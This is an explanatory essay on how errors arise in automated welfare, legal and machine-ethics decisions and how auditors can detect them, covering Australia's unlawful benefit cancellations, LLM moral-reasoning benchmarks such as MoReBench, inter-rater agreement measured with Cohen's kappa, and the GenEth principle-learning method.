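# Finding and correcting errors in automated ethical and legal decisions

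## What these systems decide and where their errors arise

An automated ethical decision system is software that issues or recommends a judgment about what is right, permitted or legally due, whether or not a person approves it. Governments use such software to grant, reduce and cancel benefits, and judges and arbitrators have begun to experiment with it. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy, build programs meant to act ethically without step-by-step human control. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 such programs in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. All these systems make mistakes, sometimes about one person and sometimes about everyone in similar circumstances. Some mistakes are obvious once someone looks, but others are hard to prove because people dispute what the right answer was.

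### Three kinds of system

Some programs apply explicit ethical principles, which a reader can find in the program's code or reasoning. EthEl, a 2000s prototype for elderly care, reminded patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to appear. The program weighed that harm and the medicine's benefit against the patient's freedom to refuse, and it alerted the doctor once the harm or lost benefit was great enough.

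Language models learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own, and they contain no list of principles that anyone could look up. A user describes a case and the model returns a verdict with reasons. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment on 31 United States federal judges. They varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy did not, while sympathy did influence the judges. Models have also moved beyond the laboratory: the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitration platform, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

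Administrative software decides legal entitlements by applying rules that a legislature passed and officials turned into code. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, sets tasks for unemployed people, such as job searches and appointments, and a largely automated system records their failures as demerit points. People with enough failures can have their income support reduced or cancelled.

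### Five places where one decision can go wrong

In an invented case, Ruth receives unemployment benefit. The law where she lives allows the benefits office to reduce or stop the payments of anyone who misses an appointment without good reason. She has fourteen days from receiving the office's letter to give her reason, and the office must consider hardship before it chooses a penalty. Software handles everything from the appointment record to the bank transfer.

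The recorded facts may be wrong. Ruth attended, but the adviser ticked the box on the wrong line, so the file shows an absence. The outcome will be unjust even if every later step is correct.

An error can also arise when the file is accurate but the program leaves out a relevant feature. Ruth did miss the appointment, because her son was in hospital. She told the office by telephone, and a clerk typed the explanation into a notes field that the program never reads.

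The program may apply a wrong rule. Suppose the office posts a letter to Ruth on 1 March, it reaches her on 5 March, and she replies on 17 March. By law she has until 19 March, 14 days after the letter arrives. But the program counts from the day of posting, so it closes the case on 15 March and treats her reply as late.

Suppose now that there is no error about the facts, the hospital visit or the deadline, but Ruth could have phoned beforehand and did not. The decision then requires weighing one missed appointment against the hardship of a parent without income. A program that recommends stopping the whole payment for four weeks has arguably weighed them wrongly.

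Finally, a system can carry out a correct judgment incorrectly. For example, the program decides to reduce a payment by one tenth for one week, but the payment module stops the whole payment.

Research on language models covers the middle of this sequence better than its beginning and end. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. But a test built on written scenarios supplies the facts and stops at the recommendation, so it cannot expose an adviser's false entry or a faulty payment module.

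The evidence is mixed on whether models overlook morally relevant features. In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues used twelve scenarios from published studies, which had already picked out the morally relevant features. Human assessors rated six models at least as highly as they rated members of the public on every question. The researchers then wrote twelve new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones. A benefits file looks much more like these new scenarios. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

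Zhu and Lazar tested newer models and found that a model may leave out of its answer a consideration that it can identify. They asked models to write marking schemes for moral dilemmas that philosophers had already written schemes for. GPT-5.4's schemes captured 88% of what the philosophers' schemes contained, but its ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored only 68% against the philosophers' schemes. Zhu and Lazar reasonably object to calling every such omission incompetence, since a good answer need not list everything. In a decision about a person's income, however, an omission that changes the result is an error whether or not the model can identify what it left out. Whether it can matters more for repairing the system, because asking the model to list the considerations before it decides may help if it can already identify them.

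### Verification and validation

A specification is a written statement of what a system is required to do. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification requires what the system ought to do.

Ruth's deadline shows that a program can match its specification and still misapply the law. If the specification counts fourteen days from receipt and a programmer counted from posting, verification will find the fault. A tester enters a letter posted on 1 March and received on 5 March, expects the case to close on 19 March, and sees it close on 15 March. But suppose the official who wrote the specification misread the statute and wrote "fourteen days from the date of the letter". The tester enters the same dates, expects 15 March, gets 15 March and records a pass. More tests against the specification will also miss the error,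 so someone has to compare the specification with the statute.

A similar error occurred in Australia. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a person's welfare payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the country's federal complaints body, found these cancellations unlawful. *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, by Wong and Mitchell for the news agency AAP, reported that they affected 964 people.

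Before each release, the employment department tested its software against its "business rules", the department's working version of the policy. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the law. Policy staff had assumed that the department's lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers had assumed that policy staff understood what the amendment implied. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, had its own system for catching decisions without a basis in legislation, but its staff also assumed the automation was lawful, so that system was unlikely to catch the error. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else.

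The same problem can arise in programs that apply ethical principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who do not consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory. The resulting program could apply that faulty interpretation exactly as it was coded.

### False alarms, misses and errors that repeat

A system that checks for something, such as grounds for a penalty, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a finding of grounds that do not exist, and a false negative is a failure to find grounds that do. Which label applies depends on what the system checks for. Wrongly refusing Ruth a payment is a false positive if the system checks whether she should lose the payment, but a false negative if it checks whether she is entitled to it. Anyone who publishes error rates should therefore state what counts as positive.

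A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are wrongful penalties and how many are missed ones. For example, software might review 1,000 missed appointments, of which 100 had no good reason behind them. It penalises 120 people, 80 rightly and 40 wrongly, and overlooks 20 whom the rules would penalise. It is right in 940 cases, or 94%, yet a third of the people it penalises don't deserve it. Those 40 people have a reason to complain, whereas the 20 who escaped a penalty will probably keep quiet, so complaints alone give a lopsided picture of the software's errors.

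It also matters whether the 40 have anything in common. If advisers occasionally ticked the wrong box, these are one-off errors, and finding one does little to help the office find the next. If all 40 replied after the program's deadline but before the legal one, the error is systematic, meaning it repeats in every case with the same relevant features. Running Ruth's case again will give the same wrong answer, so consistency is not evidence of correctness. But an investigator who understands one instance of a systematic error can search the records for the rest. The Australian cancellations were systematic because the software skipped the same legal step each time.

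### Whether there are ethical errors to find

There is no generally accepted method for deciding how much hardship should count against one missed appointment, as there is for checking a sum. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on work by Haas and colleagues, notes that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral at all. For example, failing to call about a missed appointment counts for less if the person spent the morning in intensive care, and perhaps for more if it was the fifth time. A poll can't settle the question, because popular answers can be wrong. Kilov and colleagues point out that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Experts also disagree about hard cases.

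Whether the judges or GPT-4o erred in the war crimes experiment depends on the standard used. By the letter of the law, the judges who responded to sympathy were wrong and GPT-4o was not. Posner and Saran take nearly the opposite view. They consider it a strength that human judges can depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes, and Norton (2025), a United States bankruptcy judge, quotes the passage with approval. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and that students are presumably worse judges than professionals. Their argument relies heavily on that presumption, but whether the professionals judged this case better is the question at issue. A further experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, is easier to interpret because some of the human judges' errors could not be defended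 as wise departures from the rules. The judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for errors in moral verdicts at all. An error theorist holds that moral judgments are attempts to describe moral facts but that no such facts exist, so no verdict is closer to the truth than its rival. A subjectivist holds that moral judgments report or express the attitudes of whoever makes them. On the simplest versions of either view, someone who complains that a program weighed Ruth's hardship wrongly is saying only that they would have weighed it differently.

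An auditor can find many errors without refuting the sceptic. Whether Ruth attended is a question of fact, as is whether the bank transfer matches the decision, and the statute fixes her deadline. Her son's illness is relevant because the legal test is whether she had a good reason. Even on the weighing, the sceptic must concede that if the law requires officials to consider hardship, not considering it at all is an error. The Australian cancellations were unlawful for this reason, and the Ombudsman did not have to decide whether any of them was too harsh.

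Errors of logic can also be identified with very few ethical assumptions. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) describes a question that listed reproductive procedures. Several models flagged in vitro fertilisation with human gametes but not the gestation of a human embryo in a baboon, which the paper treats as more ethically fraught. Readers can recognise the inconsistency without deciding whether either procedure is wrong, as long as they accept that an objection to the milder one should extend to the more extreme one.

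Nearly everyone also agrees on many ordinary cases. Hardly anybody would defend a care program that let a patient come to serious harm to spare them a second reminder. A program that contradicts such wide agreement has probably gone wrong, and its designers should explain its decision. Wide agreement is still not proof, since whole societies have agreed on things that their descendants found monstrous. In the remaining cases, people disagree about how to weigh the competing considerations, and an auditor may only be able to report that disagreement.

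### Detecting an error and correcting it

Detecting an error, correcting the decision and correcting the system are separate jobs. A reviewer who notices that the program counted Ruth's fourteen days from the wrong date has detected an error, but Ruth still has no money. The office corrects the decision when it restores her payment, but the next claimant whose letter arrives late will lose theirs. Changing the specification and the code protects that claimant but does not help people the program has already penalised.

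In Australia, finding the problem, stopping the cancellations and repairing the system have been spread over years. Lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, and the department paused the cancellations almost ten months later, in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software still cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the pause, under a different section of the same Act. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists repairing known system faults among the department's tasks for 2026. It lists compensation for people who suffered a loss from the unlawful cancellations separately, with its own funding.

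## Deciding what counts as the right answer

To count a system's errors, an auditor compares its decisions with a reference standard, which is a set of right answers or a procedure for producing them. If the standard contains a mistake, every decision that shares the mistake will be counted as correct. The auditor therefore needs to choose and check the standard before testing the software.

### Law, experts, the public or written principles

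Law is the obvious standard for Ruth's benefit. The office may do only what the statute allows, Ruth can read the statute, and a tribunal will apply it if she appeals. But comparing decisions with the law cannot show whether the law itself is bad. Australia's automatic cancellations, for example, would have passed a legal audit before Parliament changed the law in 2022. The law can also differ from what officials usually decide. An auditor who treats an office's past decisions as the right answers will mark its habitual mistakes as correct. This is one reason why Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had law students mark Los Angeles debt cases afresh.

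Experts can judge cases that no statute settles, and they can give reasons that others can check. A welfare adviser, for example, may know that four weeks without income usually means rent arrears. The Ethical Turing Test uses expert judgment as its standard, counting how often a program's answers match those of ethicists. This standard does not reveal errors that the experts share, perhaps because they trained in the same places or because none of them has ever lived on benefits.

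The case for public opinion is democratic. Taxpayers fund benefits and anyone might need them, so a panel of philosophers arguably shouldn't decide alone how strict the office should be. A survey can also show that the experts disagree sharply with what most people would accept. But if most respondents have little sympathy for single parents, software that penalises Ruth more heavily than a married claimant will look accurate.

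With a written set of principles, Ruth can find out in advance how the office will judge her, and an auditor can mark a new case without convening a panel. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test questions about moral dilemmas, includes 150 scenarios marked against written principles. Philosophers received a definition of one of five ethical theories and wrote marking criteria from that theory alone. Fourteen language models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics but 56.7% on a theory that derives moral rules from bargaining between self-interested people.

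Such scores measure how closely a model follows the written theory, so they cannot reveal a fault in the theory or in how it was written down. For example, the benchmark's definition of "Benthamite" utilitarianism allows well-being to mean satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs. Bentham counted pleasure and pain, so an answer he would have rejected could get a full score.

Ruth's case needs more than one standard. The statute settles the deadline and the duty to consider hardship, but a published policy or an expert panel may have to determine how much weight the hardship gets. The auditor should record which standard applies to each step before seeing any results, because otherwise the office can usually find some standard by which its software was right.

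### Making an expert answer key

Suppose the office asks three welfare lawyers to mark 200 old files, so that it can compare their answers with its software's. The lawyers first need written guidelines, which should state which facts they may take as established, which version of the law applies and what each possible answer means. "Was the penalty reasonable?" is a poor question, because one lawyer may consider the missed appointment and another the size of the penalty. Worledge and colleagues split each legal requirement into smaller questions and revised their instructions over several rounds with judges and court attorneys. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who sorted ethical programs by the theory behind them, first tested their scheme on a third of the papers and clarified whatever had led to inconsistent results.

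Each lawyer then works alone, without seeing the others' answers or the software's. A lawyer who knows what the software recommended may go along with it, and the office would then be comparing the software partly with itself. The office should measure the lawyers' agreement before they discuss their answers, because afterwards the figure will also reflect how persuasive they are.

The rule for settling disagreements should also be set before marking starts. Worledge and colleagues used the majority vote of three markers. This is quick and hard to manipulate, but two hurried lawyers can outvote the only one who read the note about Ruth's son. Tolmeijer and colleagues discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Discussion lets the careful lawyer point out the note, but a senior colleague can also use it to persuade everyone else. As a compromise, the lawyers could exchange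 reasons, vote again in private and record both votes.

Some cases will still have no agreed answer, so the answer key needs a category for them. After several rounds, Tolmeijer and colleagues labelled four papers "Ambiguous". It would help a benefits office to have two labels, one for missing facts and one for disagreement that remains once the facts are agreed. A telephone call may establish whether Ruth's son was in hospital if the file doesn't show it, but more evidence probably won't help if everyone accepts that he was and the lawyers still disagree about the penalty.

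Deleting the unclear cases would make the software look better than it is, because it should pass them to a person. How to score them depends on the purpose. Worledge and colleagues treated "Unclear" as a failure to meet the requirement when they tested their software, because it ought to flag doubtful files. They left those answers out when they counted the court's own errors, so that their total would be a minimum.

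Some writers on machine ethics argue that a machine should not act on its own when there is no moral consensus. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that declining to act is also a choice with moral consequences. If the software refers Ruth's case to an official who is on leave until Monday, the office still has to decide whether she gets paid on Friday.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two markers can agree often without much skill. If nine files in ten are in order, two people who each approve 90% of files at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that discounts this effect:

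kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same proportion of each answer but assigned the answers at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance.

On one question, whether sworn evidence supported the amount of a debt, Worledge and colleagues report agreement of 0.92 and a kappa of only 0.50. Those two figures determine the chance agreement, written here as c:

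0.50 = (0.92 − c) / (1 − c)

0.50 − 0.50c = 0.92 − c

c = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

Chance alone would have produced 84% agreement, and the markers closed half of the remaining gap.

An invented set of 100 files with almost the same figures shows why this matters. Two markers each find nine defective files, but only five files are on both lists. They agree on 92 files, those five and the 87 that both approve, and kappa is 0.51. Yet when one marker finds a defect, the other confirms it only five times in nine. For an office that wants to know whether its software catches defects, agreement on the nine files each marker finds defective matters much more than agreement on the 87.

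Kappa could not be calculated for two other requirements in the court study because the markers approved every case. Observed and chance agreement were both 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. Although the markers agreed perfectly, their answers are little use for testing the software, because without a defective case, testers cannot check whether it would catch one.

Kappa also measures agreement, not correctness. If the guidelines wrongly count Ruth's fourteen days from the date of posting, three lawyers who follow them carefully will reach a kappa of 1 and all get her deadline wrong.

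### Whether ethicists judge more reliably than other people

Agreement among ethicists is less reassuring if irrelevant details sway them as much as they sway other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people read moral dilemmas. The order shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as it shifted those of two comparison groups, and also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

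The larger experiment in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. It used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. Only 24% of participants rated the two acts as morally equal when the diversion came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order affected philosophers at least as much as the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share rose from 26% to 56%, though their larger shift may have been chance. The results for these professors also included a trapdoor version of the push.

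The wording of a choice had an even bigger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the description gave the number of people saved, and 79% did when it gave the number of deaths, although the numbers were equivalent. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

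Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect, consider other ways of describing the case and wait at least fifteen seconds. These participants took much longer to answer, but the effects did not shrink. They were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems. Unlike in 2012, the order of the dilemmas did not change philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

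In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that the two groups in the 2012 experiment were not doing the same task, because philosophers already know the trolley problem and most other people are meeting it for the first time. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers may have the same first reactions as anyone else but discard the unstable ones before they build a theory. The philosopher John Rawls reserved the term "considered judgments" for judgments that are confident, stable and about fairly ordinary cases.

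The 2015 experiment weakens part of this reply, since philosophers who reported a stable opinion beforehand shifted as much as the rest. The problem of familiar cases remains, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately used them, thinking familiarity would give experts the best chance of resisting the effect. Rini's distinction is also unaffected, because a questionnaire completed in a few minutes doesn't test what philosophers do with their intuitions over months of argument.

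Another objection is that the participants may have been rational. They could have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", which would make the certain option more attractive. But experts on framing also shifted their answers, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that these experts should know the numbers are meant exactly.

There is some evidence that moral philosophers are slightly less prone to bias than laypeople when judging moral cases. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested both groups for five biases. In one scenario, a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers changed significantly depending on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' answers did not. The disease problem did sway the philosophers.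 Across all five scenarios, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and in the discussion under their article, Horvath and Wiegmann accepted that correcting for testing several effects would make the shark result non-significant as well.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of. This is weak evidence, since people in most professions value their own training. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, makes the more modest claim that philosophers can help people choose between moral theories because they understand those theories well, whether or not their own moral beliefs are more often true than other people's.

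This suggests that an answer key should rely on ethicists more for the list of relevant considerations than for the final verdict. Independent marking is also vulnerable, because if three ethicists read the same files in the same order and wording, the same bias may push them all in the same direction and produce a high kappa. Each marker should therefore get the files in a different random order, and a few files should appear in two wordings.

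### The dispute over MoReBench

The main part of the benchmark roughly follows that advice, since it grades the considerations in an answer and rarely the verdict. Chiu and colleagues collected 23,018 grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas from 53 experts in moral philosophy. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 to +3, and a second expert edited the list.

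In one dilemma, a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness on a Himalayan expedition, and the leader must decide whether to continue towards the summit, where the team could collect valuable medical data. An answer gains three points for considering that sickness in the strongest climber may mean danger for the others. Recommending that the team leave Alex behind counts three points against the answer. The final score is the total weight of the good criteria the answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, as a percentage of the weight of all the criteria.

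Chiu and colleagues used a language model to grade mainly the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their answers. On average, this reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about how moral considerations relate to one another. The researchers concluded that skill at mathematics and coding had not carried over to moral reasoning.

Two human markers agreed well (kappa 0.75) on whether an answer met a given criterion. The second expert edited the first expert's list of criteria instead of writing a separate one, so nobody measured whether two experts would have chosen the same criteria.

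Another check by Chiu and colleagues casts doubt on the criteria. Experts wrote high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and a second group wrote equally careful answers for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is good evidence that the criteria don't favour one conclusion. But trained philosophers also appear to have lost nearly half the marks. The loss would be smaller if scores run from −1 to 1, as the printed formula implies, because 0.53 would then correspond to about 77%. The experts also had only about 500 words. Even so, a model that scores 60% or 70% may not be doing badly by human standards.

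Zhu and Lazar blame much of the gap on the criteria. Chiu and colleagues had asked for criteria that were "highly specific" to the case but that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. An expert can do both, but it is easy to write a criterion so specific that many good answers fail it. For example, one criterion for a dilemma about refusing medication required the answer to explain that refusal would leave the therapist without a clear way forward, which many good answers would never mention.

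In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those it found too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the rewrites. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. For the five models Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, almost all of the gain came from the rewritten criteria, where scores rose from 52–59% to 94–97%.

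Some gain was inevitable because a broader criterion is easier to meet. Any discussion of how refusal might affect treatment now meets the medication criterion. When nearly every answer passes, a criterion no longer separates good answers from mediocre ones. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. But Gemma also scored higher on the original criteria, so those had not separated strong models from weak ones very well either.

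The 44% figure depends on the judge. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the human criteria and Kimi K2.5 rejected 30%. The three models that Zhu and Lazar used as judges unanimously rejected 24% of the human criteria and only 6% of those written by AI models, so the human lists probably have a real defect. But language models may be biased toward criteria phrased like their own, so a panel of philosophers who did not know who wrote each criterion would be a better judge.

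Zhu and Lazar base their other main argument on the lists of criteria that models wrote when asked. According to a model acting as judge, these captured most of the human lists. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 89.0%, but LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2%, and LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. In their ordinary answers, the small models captured 53% to 58%, compared with 68% to 72% for the three large ones.

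Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, but the measure may be lenient. The judge only had to decide whether a human criterion made the same underlying point as something in the model's list, and a list of twenty broad remarks about harm, fairness and everyone's interests will touch on most points in most dilemmas. A stricter comparison, using a numerical measure of text similarity, found no close match for 46.5% of the points in the human lists. That figure is probably too high, since two sentences can express the same concern in very different words. A useful control would compare each human list with a model's list for an unrelated dilemma. If the unrelated lists matched 70% of the human points, a score of 89% would be much less impressive.

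Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only the models or only the humans listed, using 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the humans. Across 11 models, 5,748 considerations appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the human lists. But 2,559 of the models' extra considerations concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count such advice as a moral consideration. The two sides were nearly equal on consequences, harms and benefits.

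The lower original scores and the higher rewritten scores are therefore both weak evidence of how well models reason about morality. The dispute also shows that the right level of detail in an answer key depends on the key's purpose. An essay on the Himalayan dilemma can be good without mentioning grant funding, but a good decision about Ruth has to mention her son's stay in hospital. A criterion that asks only for "personal circumstances" would pass a decision that left it out.

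### Auditing the key before using it

Even a small error rate in the answer key limits what a test can show. If 5% of the key's yes-or-no answers are wrong, a faultless system will score 95%, and a system that makes exactly the same mistakes as the key will score 100%. One product's two-point lead over another might then come entirely from errors in the key.

To estimate the answer key's error rate, the auditor can have a new expert answer a random sample of its entries from the file and the statute, without seeing the key. Every mismatch needs investigation, since the new expert may be wrong. Rechecking only the cases where the software and the key disagree tends to raise the software's score, because it corrects the key wherever the software was right but never uncovers the mistakes that both made.

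Deliberately bad answers are a good test of marking criteria. Chiu and colleagues had experts write weak, middling and strong answers to the same dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly. An auditor should add a fluent answer full of generalities and an otherwise excellent one that omits the decisive fact. If either scores well, the criteria are too loose. If a language model does the marking, the auditor should check it in the same way. The model Chiu and colleagues chose scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with human markers, on a measure that penalises both wrongly judging a criterion to be met and wrongly judging it to be unmet.

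The choice of experts needs checking as well. Of those who wrote the MoReBench criteria, 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada and 74% were men. An office could ask people outside the group, including claimants' representatives, to challenge the answers. After Tolmeijer and colleagues classified a set of programs, they sent the results to 45 people who had written the programs. Three assessors had already discussed the classifications over several rounds, but comments from the 18 people who replied still led to changes for four papers.

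Once the auditor has corrected the answer key, the office should date it, note which version of the law it reflects and finalize it before scoring any software. Mistakes will still turn up later, and whoever corrects one should rescore every system tested with the old key, including those that passed.

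## Building rules from ethicists' judgments and finding a mistake in them

An answer key covers only the cases in it, but a working system also has to decide cases that no expert has judged. One solution is to derive a general rule from the experts' verdicts. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that does this in conversation with an ethicist. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, also built EthEl, the medication-reminding prototype. GenEth is old and its examples are small, but anyone can follow each step from verdict to rule by hand, including the steps that introduce a mistake.

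The Andersons follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to another. Ross relied on intuition to tell which duty takes priority in a particular case. A program needs a rule for this, and *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) describes learning one from cases on which ethicists agree. Their example was a doctor whose patient refuses treatment. The scoring scheme allowed only 18 different cases, and from the verdicts on four of them a program learned a rule that decided the other 14 correctly. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if it would cause any harm or lose the patient a great benefit. Someone can check every answer when there are only 18 cases, but the driving example in the GenEth paper has far too many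 for that.

### Turning a dilemma into numbers

When a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, the car has to decide whether to take control. The Andersons list five ethically relevant features of this decision: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each feature comes with a duty to maximise or minimise it, and here the car should maximise all five.

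GenEth scores an action on each duty, with a positive number for how far the action satisfies the duty or a negative number for how far it violates it. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on a clear road. In the order just given, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicists prefer taking control, so GenEth subtracts the second row from the first and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). This row of differences between the better action and the worse one is called a "case" in GenEth. The program also stores the reverse, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), as an example of the two actions in the wrong order.

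Anderson and Anderson give six driving cases:

| What the driver is doing | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifting in and out of the lane on a clear road | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding to hospital with a passenger | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
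| Braking for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Approaching a person without braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

### Learning the principle

A principle in GenEth is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference, or lower bound, between two actions on one or more duties. One action counts as preferable to another if it meets every bound in at least one clause. The program starts with one clause whose bounds are so low that every ordering passes, right or wrong. It then raises the bounds step by step until no wrong ordering passes. If this also rejects a right ordering, the program adds another clause that accepts it. It stops when only the right orderings pass, and all of them do.

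The first case is the driver avoiding an object. The program has only three duties so far (collision, lane and autonomy), and the difference in each can range from −2 to 2. The right ordering is (0, 0, 2) and the wrong one is (0, 0, −2). The program raises the lower bound on autonomy from −2 to −1, which excludes the wrong ordering, so it stops.

This first principle gives the wrong result for the drifting driver. It rejects the right ordering, (0, 2, −2), because the loss of autonomy is too large, and accepts the wrong one, (0, −2, 2). GenEth raises the lane bound in the existing clause to −1, which excludes the wrong ordering. It then adds a clause that requires only a lane difference of at least 1, which accepts the right one.

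After all six cases, an action is preferable if it meets any one of these clauses (the names are added here for convenience):

- Lane clause: lane at least 1.
- Collision clause: collision at least 1.
- Harm clause: harm at least 1.
- Speed clause: speed at least 1 and harm at least −1.
- Default clause: lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1.

This principle orders the actions correctly in all six cases. GenEth raises the bounds only as far as the cases require, because a looser rule also covers situations that nobody has entered. Its verdicts on new cases are therefore provisional. Anderson and Anderson's earlier paper on the program, *GENETH*, illustrates this with a single duty. If one action satisfies the duty (+1) and the other violates it (−1), the program sets a bound of −1. But a difference of 0 also meets that bound, although neither action is then better than the other.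 The program raises the bound to 1 only after it is given further cases.

### Contradictory verdicts

GenEth checks each new case against the old ones. If two cases have the same feature values but opposite verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist to change one of the verdicts, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale for an existing feature.

Anderson and Anderson go through such a conversation about a patient who hasn't taken a medicine on time. The program has to decide whether to notify an overseer. In two of the cases, the patient doesn't want the medicine. The ethicist says not to notify when the medicine would make the patient a little more comfortable, but to notify when it would remove debilitating symptoms. The scale has only one degree of benefit, so the two cases look identical. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist adds a second degree.

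A later case again involved a small benefit, but this patient didn't respond at all. The ethicist said to notify, which contradicted the verdict on the patient who declined a little extra comfort. This time the ethicist resolved the contradiction by adding a new feature, interaction with the patient. A related check had already led the ethicist to add respect for autonomy. GenEth assumes that the better action must do better on at least one duty, so when the ethicist said not to notify although the only listed feature, benefit, favoured notifying, the program prompted the ethicist for the missing feature.

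The program can also reveal contradictions between cases whose numbers differ. Because a clause sets only lower bounds, a case that satisfies it will still satisfy it if any of the case's numbers goes up. Suppose the ethicists would take control from the drifting driver, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), but not in a case that is the same except that taking control reduces the driver's autonomy less, (0, 2, −1, 0, 0). No set of lower bounds can accept the first case and reject the second, so either one of the verdicts is wrong or the list of features is incomplete.

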